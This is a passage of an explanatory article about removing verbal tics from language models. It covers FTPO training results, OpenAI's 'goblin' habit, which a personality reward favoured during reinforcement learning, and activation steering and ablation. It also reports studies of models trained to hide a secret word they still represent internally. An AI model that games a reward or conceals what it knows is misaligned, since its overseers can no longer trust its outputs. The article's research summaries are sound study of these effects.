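The third term is the average of (y − y₀)² over all the other tokens in the vocabulary, so any movement away from y₀ adds to the loss. With the published settings, the loss is the first term plus 0.05 times the second and 0.4 times the third. If every logit in the vocabulary moved by 1, the second term would add 0.0125 to the loss and the third would add 0.4.

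Both terms use logits rather than probabilities because softmax raises every other token's probability when "Elara" becomes less likely. A penalty on changes in probability would push unrelated logits down to cancel that increase. With FTPO, a name outside the chosen list keeps roughly its old logit and gains a little probability, as it would if "Elara" were masked.

Paech and colleagues tested what the safeguards contribute by training Gemma 3 12B on 10,000 examples and changing one setting at a time. GPT-5 scored the writing out of 100.

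| Setting | Writing quality | Banned patterns removed | Average change in chosen logits | Average change in rejected logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 67.9 | 85% | +1.23 | −3.93 |
| Margin raised to 16 | 19.6 | 98% | +1.48 | −7.02 |
| No tether on targets | 39.7 | 95% | −2.91 | −8.31 |
| Strong tether on targets | 69.7 | 56% | +1.18 | −1.50 |

The original model scored 67.8. With the default settings, training mostly lowered the rejected token and raised the substitutes only slightly. With a margin of 16, the first term was almost always active, and the model ended up repeating single words. Without the tether on targets, even the chosen tokens' logits fell. A strong tether preserved the quality of the writing but left almost half of the banned patterns.

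### How much of the habit training removes

The main comparison used the same banlists as the test of the sampler. DPO used the same training examples, but with only one chosen token in each. Training with both methods stopped when the model preferred the chosen tokens in 85% of cases. The models then wrote stories from 1,000 prompts outside the training data. Vocabulary variety is measured relative to the original Gemma 3 12B.

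| Training | Patterns on the list | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Vocabulary variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO removed more of the banned patterns than DPO at every list size and kept the quality score within about a point of the original, while DPO lost between 5 and 13 points. A higher β kept DPO's quality loss below 1%, but it then removed only 75% of the patterns on a 1,000-item list, compared with 94% for FTPO.

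After FTPO with the list of 2,000, the model scored about 3 percentage points lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and about 4 points lower on a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 judged its very long stories. With the list of 8,000 it lost nothing on either test, so these differences may be partly noise.

The method also worked on Mistral Small 3.2, where a list of 1,000 patterns led to 89% suppression with no loss of quality. Llama 3.3 70B tended to become repetitive under this kind of training, so Paech and colleagues changed only its output layer, which converts the final activations into logits. Suppression in that model reached only 66%.

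Even in Gemma, the training changed only the output layer and the five layers before it. The earlier layers, which determine what is happening in the story, did not change. The retrained model probably still writes "Princess" in the same stories and has only learned to follow it with a different name.

Paech and colleagues also gave the retrained models the prompts that ask for a banned phrase. They conclude that FTPO, like a soft ban, removes most banned patterns from ordinary writing but still allows them on request. That is useful for getting rid of a verbal tic, but someone who wanted a model never to produce a certain word would still need a mask or a filter.

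The suppression figures count only patterns on the banlist. Overused words often come in groups. Paech and colleagues listed the 120 most overused words of each of 67 models, and "flickered", "flicker" and "flickering" were each on more than 92% of the lists. "Muttered", "murmured" and "whispered" were each on more than two-thirds. Banning one word from such a group would leave the others available as substitutes, although a list of thousands of patterns will often include several of them.

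Paech and colleagues also grouped models and several human authors by their most overused words and phrases. The Gemma model retrained with FTPO was closer to the human authors than any other model in the comparison. This suggests that the training did not just replace one set of words and phrases typical of models with another. However, the grouping is based on ranked lists, so it does not show how often the model used any particular substitute.

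### Where the goblins came from

In the cases above, researchers started with a list of words and trained models not to use them. OpenAI's goblin problem, by contrast, was a habit that its own training had created.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the release and "gremlin" 52% more often, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

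GPT-5.4 used the words even more often, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as other responses.

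A playful prompt could explain why Nerdy responses had more goblins, but not why the number grew from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes many answers, a scoring system rewards some of them, and the weights change to make similar answers more likely. Its staff used Codex to compare answers to the same task that did and didn't contain "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

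That comparison is strong evidence that the reward encouraged the habit, but it doesn't show which features of the answers the reward favoured. Answers with a goblin may also have been more whimsical in other ways. If the reward favoured whimsical metaphors in general, that would help to explain why mentions of other creatures increased too. When OpenAI searched the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, it also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

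Users noticed the same variety. A user quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* found it hilarious that GPT-5.5 kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases reported by users, including "sensible little goblin" and "Tragic little digital swamp creature". The second phrase is clearly the same joke, but a search for the creatures that OpenAI named would miss it.

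The habit also spread beyond the personality that had produced it. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. The model uses the same weights in both cases, and reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a habit will stay in the setting where it was rewarded.

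OpenAI describes a second route, through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Developers often take these examples from earlier models. If some of them contain the word "goblin", the next model learns to use it, and its answers may in turn become examples. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many examples with both words in its fine-tuning data.

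### Repairing the cause

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Retiring the personality removed the prompt that most encouraged these words but left the model's weights unchanged. For future training, the company removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added the rule against goblins to the model's instructions in Codex.

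Removing the reward has an advantage over any ban because it doesn't depend on a list of words. Training no longer favours the metaphor, whichever creature it uses. If training had instead penalised "goblin" and kept the original reward, the model could have avoided the penalty and still earned a high score by writing "gremlin".

Even after the reward was removed, a model could still learn the habit from older models' answers, so the training data also needed filtering. Filtering training data applies a banlist at an earlier stage and has the same weaknesses. A filter for goblins, gremlins and the other named creatures would miss "digital swamp creature". It could also discard useful text, such as an explanation of how pigeons navigate. OpenAI does not say how its filter separated the habit from ordinary uses of the same words.

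The Codex rule covers more than a filter for the named words would, because its list of creatures ends with "other animals or creatures". It allows creatures that are clearly relevant to the user's query. Gizmodo found the rule twice in the prompt. A rule against platitudes appears just before the second copy and bans both "I will do X rather than Y" and "I will do X, not Y". OpenAI evidently expected that banning only one form would leave the model free to use the other.

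OpenAI did not publish counts of creature words in Codex with and without the instruction, so it is unclear how often GPT-5.5 broke the rule or what it wrote when it obeyed. It may have described a bug literally, or it may have used another whimsical comparison that the rule did not cover. OpenAI did publish a command that starts Codex with the goblin lines removed from its instructions. Someone could use it to give GPT-5.5 the same tasks with and without the rule, then count the mentions of goblins and other creatures and the playful metaphors of every kind. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

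OpenAI says that removing the reward and filtering the data make goblins less likely to appear too often, but no figures have been published from a model trained after both changes. Showing which change mattered more would also require measuring the effect of each one separately.

OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. There seem to be no reports of the goblin habit in either model, as would be expected if the repair worked. But people noticed the original habit because goblins are so out of place in a conversation about software, and a more ordinary metaphor could have replaced them without attracting much attention, even if the models overused it.

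## Changing an internal direction instead of blocking a word

OpenAI dealt with the goblins by changing how it trained later models. Someone with access to a model's activations can also weaken a habit while the model writes by altering the vectors that make a group of related words likely.

### How researchers find a direction

A direction is a vector along which a model's activations vary as a concept or behaviour becomes stronger or weaker. The simplest way to find one is to compare two sets of text. Researchers run the model on text that shows the behaviour and on text that doesn't, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

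d = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

where h is the activation vector at a chosen position. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) uses this difference of means to find directions for emotions such as joy and anger.

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, so the choice of comparison determines which words the direction covers. Comparing answers full of creature metaphors with literal answers about the same software bugs should leave something that goblins, gremlins and trolls share. Comparing answers about goblins with answers about gremlins would cancel that shared part, much as happened with "No" and "Never" in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. Removing the resulting direction might then do little more than masking "goblin" would.

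A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without such a comparison. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of parts. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write its two steps as

a = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·a + b_dec

The first step turns h into a much longer list of numbers, a, most of which are zero. The second step rebuilds h as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec. Each column is the direction of one feature, and its weight, taken from a, measures how active the feature is. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most.

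### What ablation and steering do to the next word

Directional ablation removes the part of h that lies along a direction. For a vector r of length 1,

h′ = h − (r·h)r

where the dot product r·h measures how much of the direction is present. Steering adds a multiple of a direction d, whatever h already contains:

h′ = h + αd

A negative α weakens the behaviour and a positive one strengthens it.

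At the last layer, ignoring normalisation, token i's logit is u_i·h, where u_i is the token's output vector. Ablating r lowers that logit by (r·h)(u_i·r). The factor r·h is the same for every token, while u_i·r measures how closely the token's output vector lines up with r, so the logits of words that line up with r fall together.

Take an invented model with two-dimensional activations, where h = (2, 1) and r = (1, 0).

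| Word | Output vector | Probability at first | "Goblin" masked | r ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goblin | (2, 0) | 0.51 | 0 | 0.11 |
| gremlin | (1.8, 0.1) | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| bug | (0.2, 2) | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

The mask raises the probabilities of "gremlin" and "bug" by the same proportion, so the combined probability of "goblin" and "gremlin" falls only from 0.90 to 0.79. Ablation changes h to (0, 1), which lowers the logit of "goblin" by 4 and that of "gremlin" by 3.6, but that of "bug" by only 0.4. This reduces the combined probability of "goblin" and "gremlin" from 0.90 to 0.22.

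Ablation still leaves an 11% chance of "goblin". Applying the mask as well would rule out "goblin" and leave a 13% chance of "gremlin".

Steering with α = −2 along r gives the same result as ablation here, because h contains two units of r. Elsewhere in the text, where h is already (0, 1), ablation changes nothing, but the same steering moves h to (−2, 1) and raises the probability of "bug" from 0.78 to 0.99. Steering by a fixed amount can therefore distort text in which the habit was never present.

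Ablation has a related flaw. Where h is (−1, 1), the model is already steering clear of creatures and gives "goblin" a probability of only 2%. Ablation resets the first number to zero, which raises "goblin" to 11%. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, avoid this by removing the component only when it is positive:

h′ = h − [max(0, h·w) / ‖w‖²]·w

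where w is a direction of any length.

Real models also rescale the activations before computing the logits. In the first example, ablation shortens h from 2.24 to 1. Rescaling h to its original length would enlarge what the ablation left and raise "bug" to 0.97.

The example assumes that related words have similar output vectors. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the logits of related words rise and fall together in real models. It compared the logits of models before and after extra training. In a small model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the training raised the logit of "cake" at 29,862 of 30,000 positions in ordinary web text. When the researchers grouped the words whose logits rose together in a similar model, one group included "Cake", "culinary", "Bakery" and the Chinese words for baking and cooking. A mask on the English word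 would miss the Chinese ones. The comparison used only logits, so it doesn't establish that a single direction connects these words.

Researchers can also use a single direction to rank a whole vocabulary. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) derived a direction from pairs of words such as "bomb" and "garden", then measured how far each of 71,583 words shifted a model's activations along it when placed in a prompt. Separate halves of the test prompts produced nearly the same ranking.

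### The Taboo experiment

The Taboo study by Candussio and colleagues is the only experiment described here that compares steering to a prompt rule and to two decoding constraints on the same banned words. The models could use up to 30 words to describe the target word on each of the 194 cards.

Candussio and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B using one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for each forbidden word. To choose it, they gave the model the sentence "La parola vietata è" ("The forbidden word is") followed by the word, and took the feature most active on that word at layer 29 of 34. At each step of the description, they averaged the directions of the features for that card's forbidden words and pushed the activations away from this average, by an amount proportional to the length of the activation vector.

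One decoding constraint masked every token that could begin a forbidden word or a related word. The other checked each finished word and went back if it was forbidden. The table gives percentages of Gemma's descriptions.

| Method | Valid | Forbidden word used exactly | Only a related form used | Target word given away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0 | 52.1 | 12.3 | 1.5 |
| Rule in the prompt | 91.2 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
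| Token mask | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Check on finished words | 96.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| SAE steering | 55.7 | 31.4 | 11.9 | 1.0 |

The mask achieved its near-perfect score by blocking far more than the forbidden words. It blocked 469 tokens per card on average. For "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise, it blocked 2,171. One forbidden phrase was "per la miseria", so the mask blocked the common words "per" and "la" and anything that began like them. The check on finished words left all of these available and still let no forbidden word through.

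The remaining failures under both constraints were descriptions that contained the target word itself, which the prompt had not told the models to avoid. This was a bigger problem for gpt-oss-20b, which, with reasoning turned on, gave away the target in 4.1% of unrestricted descriptions, 7.7% under the mask and 12.4% under the check on finished words. This is probably because the target was often the best remaining word once its closest associates were unavailable, so the decoder replaced a banned word with one that made the description fail.

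Eight people also tried to guess the target words from the models' descriptions. They guessed correctly from 23.4% of the descriptions written under a prompt rule, 38.1% of those written under decoding constraints and 31.0% of those written with steering. They guessed correctly from 85% of the descriptions other people wrote with time to think and 95% of those other people gave spontaneously.

The differences between the three methods are weak evidence that one works better than another. The percentages correspond to 15 of 64, 24 of 63 and 9 of 29 descriptions, which together give the study's overall success rate of 30.77%. With only 29 steered descriptions, the true rate for steering could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 49%. The models also differed between groups, since the steered descriptions all came from Gemma and the others included some by gpt-oss-20b.

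Steering had a much clearer effect on which language the model used. Of the steered descriptions, 44.83% switched wholly or partly out of Italian, compared with 6.35% under decoding constraints and none under a prompt rule. A feature that is active on an Italian word may partly represent that the text is Italian, so steering against it could also push the model out of Italian. Forbidden words that were translated may also have inflated the 55.7% success rate for steering.

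### Why steering did poorly at Taboo

Candussio and colleagues conclude that changing internal representations cannot by itself match an explicit rule about words, but their experiment supports this only for the steering method they tested. They also suggest that steering keeps the associations a model needs for an informative description, while decoding constraints lose some of them, which is doubtful.

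The steered model's prompt contained only the target word and the instructions on length and format, so the fair comparison is with the unrestricted model, which had the same prompt. Steering raised the share of valid descriptions from 34.0% to 55.7%, a substantial effect for a model that was not told which words were forbidden. The study did not test steering and a prompt rule together.

The features may also have been the wrong ones. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and compared the words that activated each feature with the words it promoted. In the early layers the two lists often matched. In the last third of each model they hardly overlapped, and amplifying a feature mainly made the words it promoted more likely. Layer 29 is in the last third of Gemma 3 4B, so a feature that was highly active on a forbidden word might have promoted different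 words.

When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified a layer 8 feature that was active on the word "primary", the model wrote "school" over and over, as though continuing the phrase "primary school". A layer 22 feature that promoted "hair" worked much better, and at moderate strength the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it.

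Averaging the features weakened the push further. If a card has five forbidden words with five different features, each gets only a fifth of the total push.

The results give little evidence that steering removed whole concepts. Removing the concept of cooking, for example, should make both "cook" and "cooked" rarer. The share of descriptions with an exact forbidden word fell by 40%, but the share with only a related form barely changed, from 12.3% to 11.9%. This evidence is indirect, because a description that lost the exact word but kept a related form would move from the first group to the second. The second group could stay the same size even if related forms became rarer.

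The claim that steering produces more informative descriptions depends mainly on the results with Gemma as the judge. The target was among Gemma's ten most likely guesses for 21.1% of steered descriptions, compared with 17.5% under the mask and 17.0% under the check on finished words. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the order was reversed, with 5.7% for steering, 7.7% for the mask and 8.8% for the check. Also, 43% of the steered descriptions still contained a forbidden word or a related form. The game's makers forbid those words because they are the best clues, so steered descriptions may have been easier to guess because they broke the rules. Scoring only the valid descriptions would show whether steering has any advantage.

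Taboo is also a poor test of how steering affects a stylistic habit. Describing a carpenter without the word "wood" still requires the concept of wood, so removing the concept makes the task harder. A model that habitually mentions goblins doesn't need the concept of goblins to explain a software bug.

### Words that a model represents but never writes

A model can still represent a word internally after training has stopped it from writing that word. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a different form of Taboo. Each version had one secret word, such as "smile", and learned from conversations in which one speaker gave hints and the other guessed wrongly. The word never appeared in these conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints. When asked for the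 word directly, none of the 20 models gave it.

Cywiński and colleagues looked for the secret word inside the models using the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to the activations of an earlier layer to show which tokens they would produce. While the "smile" model wrote its hints, the probability of "smile" rose sharply between about layers 30 and 37 of 42, then fell before the output. For each of ten prompts per model, the researchers then averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the whole reply, leaving out the words the model had written. The secret word ranked first on at least one prompt for 7 of the 20 models, and in the top five for 15.

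These models are an extreme case because their training required them to represent the secret word. Their hints depended on the word closely enough that another language model, Gemma 3 12B, identified it for 19 of the 20 models. Training a model to avoid "delve" does not require it to keep representing the word. The experiment shows that training can suppress a word without removing its representation, but it does not show how often ordinary training does this.

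*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that was trained to hide the word "gold" but sometimes gave it in another language. The paper suggests that the training had suppressed only the English token.

### A direction for backtracking

Reasoning models make the difference between a word and the behaviour behind it easier to test. They often backtrack, or go back over their own work, and tend to start with a reflection marker such as "wait". But backtracking doesn't require the word. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models that reason without writing anything down settled on one answer and later changed to another in 32% of cases.

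Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for a direction that triggers backtracking in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used GPT-4o to mark where the model backtracked in 300 pieces of reasoning. To get the direction, they averaged the activations at those places and subtracted the average over all the reasoning. It worked best when they took the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. The activations that lead to "wait" are therefore present well before a mask on the word could act.

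Adding this direction at layer 10 of 32 made the model write "wait" and "hmm" more often. The direction must act through the layers that follow rather than by directly raising the scores of those words, because its dot product with the output vectors for "wait" and "but" was not significantly positive. Directions from later layers did align with these output vectors, but they were less effective for steering.

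Ward and colleagues also found almost the same direction in the base model, which had not been trained to reason. The base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack, but neither model's direction made the base model backtrack. Because the same direction can have different effects in two closely related models, one that weakens a behavior in one version of a model needs to be tested again in the next.

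The direction is only part of the mechanism, since it was often present when the model did not backtrack and sometimes absent when it did. The study covered one model and measured the effect of steering by counting "wait" and "hmm", so a change in vocabulary alone could have affected the result. However, the study compared this count with judgments by GPT-4o and by people, and found it acceptable as a rough measure.

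Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three open models with 32 billion parameters each, using measures that don't depend on particular words. In 84% to 89% of the reasoning they collected, a model proposed only one answer, but it typically stated that answer several times and checked it in between.

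After each proposed answer, the researchers made the model complete the sentence "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They then calculated a confidence direction by subtracting the average activations for 100 low-confidence answers from those for 100 high-confidence ones. Adding this direction after a proposed answer reduced the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or similar by 22 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. Subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points.

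Continuously adding the direction from partway through the reasoning made the models propose 4.18 fewer answers on average and write 1,323 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy. The models were therefore checking less, rather than starting the same checks with a different word, as they might if only "wait" were masked.

Counting how often a model writes "wait" isn't enough to judge the effect of changing a direction, because two directions can suppress the same words equally well and differ greatly in what else they change. Cheng and colleagues built a second direction by comparing a model's last proposed answer with earlier ones that it had gone on to check. This direction changed the probability of "wait" and similar words about as much as the confidence direction did. However, switching from subtracting it to adding it moved the model's stated confidence by only 0.6 to 1.2 points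 on the ten-point scale, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 for the confidence direction.

### Steering a writing style

There is much less evidence about habits of style. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests steering vectors on 36 stylistic preferences and notes that earlier work mostly covered a few traits or narrow uses such as sentiment and safety. No published experiment appears to have ablated a direction for a verbal tic and counted the tic's near equivalents before and after.

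General tests suggest that instructing a model usually works better than steering it. *AxBench* (2025) measures how well different methods make a model include a given concept in its answers. It chooses the best steering strength on half of the instructions and scores the method on the other half. Arad and colleagues repeated the sparse autoencoder (SAE) part of the test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features that clearly promoted the words associated with them.

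| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| SAE steering, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, all features, repeated | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE steering, selected features | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Choosing better features helped, but the instruction still scored about twice as high. The selected features are also a smaller and probably easier set, so the last row overstates how well steering would work for an arbitrary concept.

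AxBench tests adding a concept, whereas a ban has to remove one. Wu and colleagues report that steering is often less effective than prompting at removing concepts too. They trained directions on pairs of answers with and without a concept, so that adding the direction favoured the answer with the concept and removing it favoured the one without. For suppression, these directions worked about as well as those from an older training method on Gemma 2 models and better on the larger Gemma 3 models.

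Steering at least avoids naming the unwanted word in the prompt. A developer could also use steering to weaken the habit and add a mask to block one word.

### When the rest of the model compensates

The arithmetic for ablation is exact only at the last layer. After a change at an earlier layer, later layers receive different activations and can partly restore what the ablation removed, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested this by disabling attention heads one at a time. Later parts of the model often made up for some of the loss, but the amount varied between heads and the process was noisy.

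*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for self-repair than the model detecting damage and responding to it. In this account, some parts of a model always counteract a signal in proportion to its strength. When an ablation removes the signal, that opposition disappears too, so the total effect is smaller than expected.

They tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the signal for the answer. The researchers weakened that signal by degrees and measured how much each of 81 later parts contributed to the correct answer. The contribution of part r was close to a straight line,

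E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ

where λ is the strength of the original signal, 1 in the normal model and 0 when the signal is gone. If γ_r is −1 and own_r is 0.5, the part lowers the correct answer's score by 0.5 in the normal model and raises it by 0.5 after the ablation. The ablation therefore appears to do one unit less damage than it would have done alone.

Of the 81 parts, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 parts, which offset the ablation, and positive for 16, which added to it. The researchers chose parts linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the balance could be different for other parts. A lasting restraint on creature words would also offset an ablation of the goblin direction, and "goblin" and "gremlin" would fall less than the last-layer calculation predicts.

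A model can also correct itself partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them toward an unrelated subject. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability while they amplified a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question. Its new explanation still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

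Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered replies, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the 7,892 replies included a restart. The count included only restarts that the model announced, so it would miss an unannounced return to the subject. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised its rate to 14.8%.

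The restarts seem to be mostly a reaction to the text already in the reply. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the same model an off-topic opening without steering it, the model corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of replies. Steering toward an unrelated subject produces off-topic text, but steering away from goblins should not, because an answer about a software bug stays on topic when it doesn't mention goblins. Announced restarts are therefore less likely when steering removes a verbal tic, although nobody appears to have tested this.
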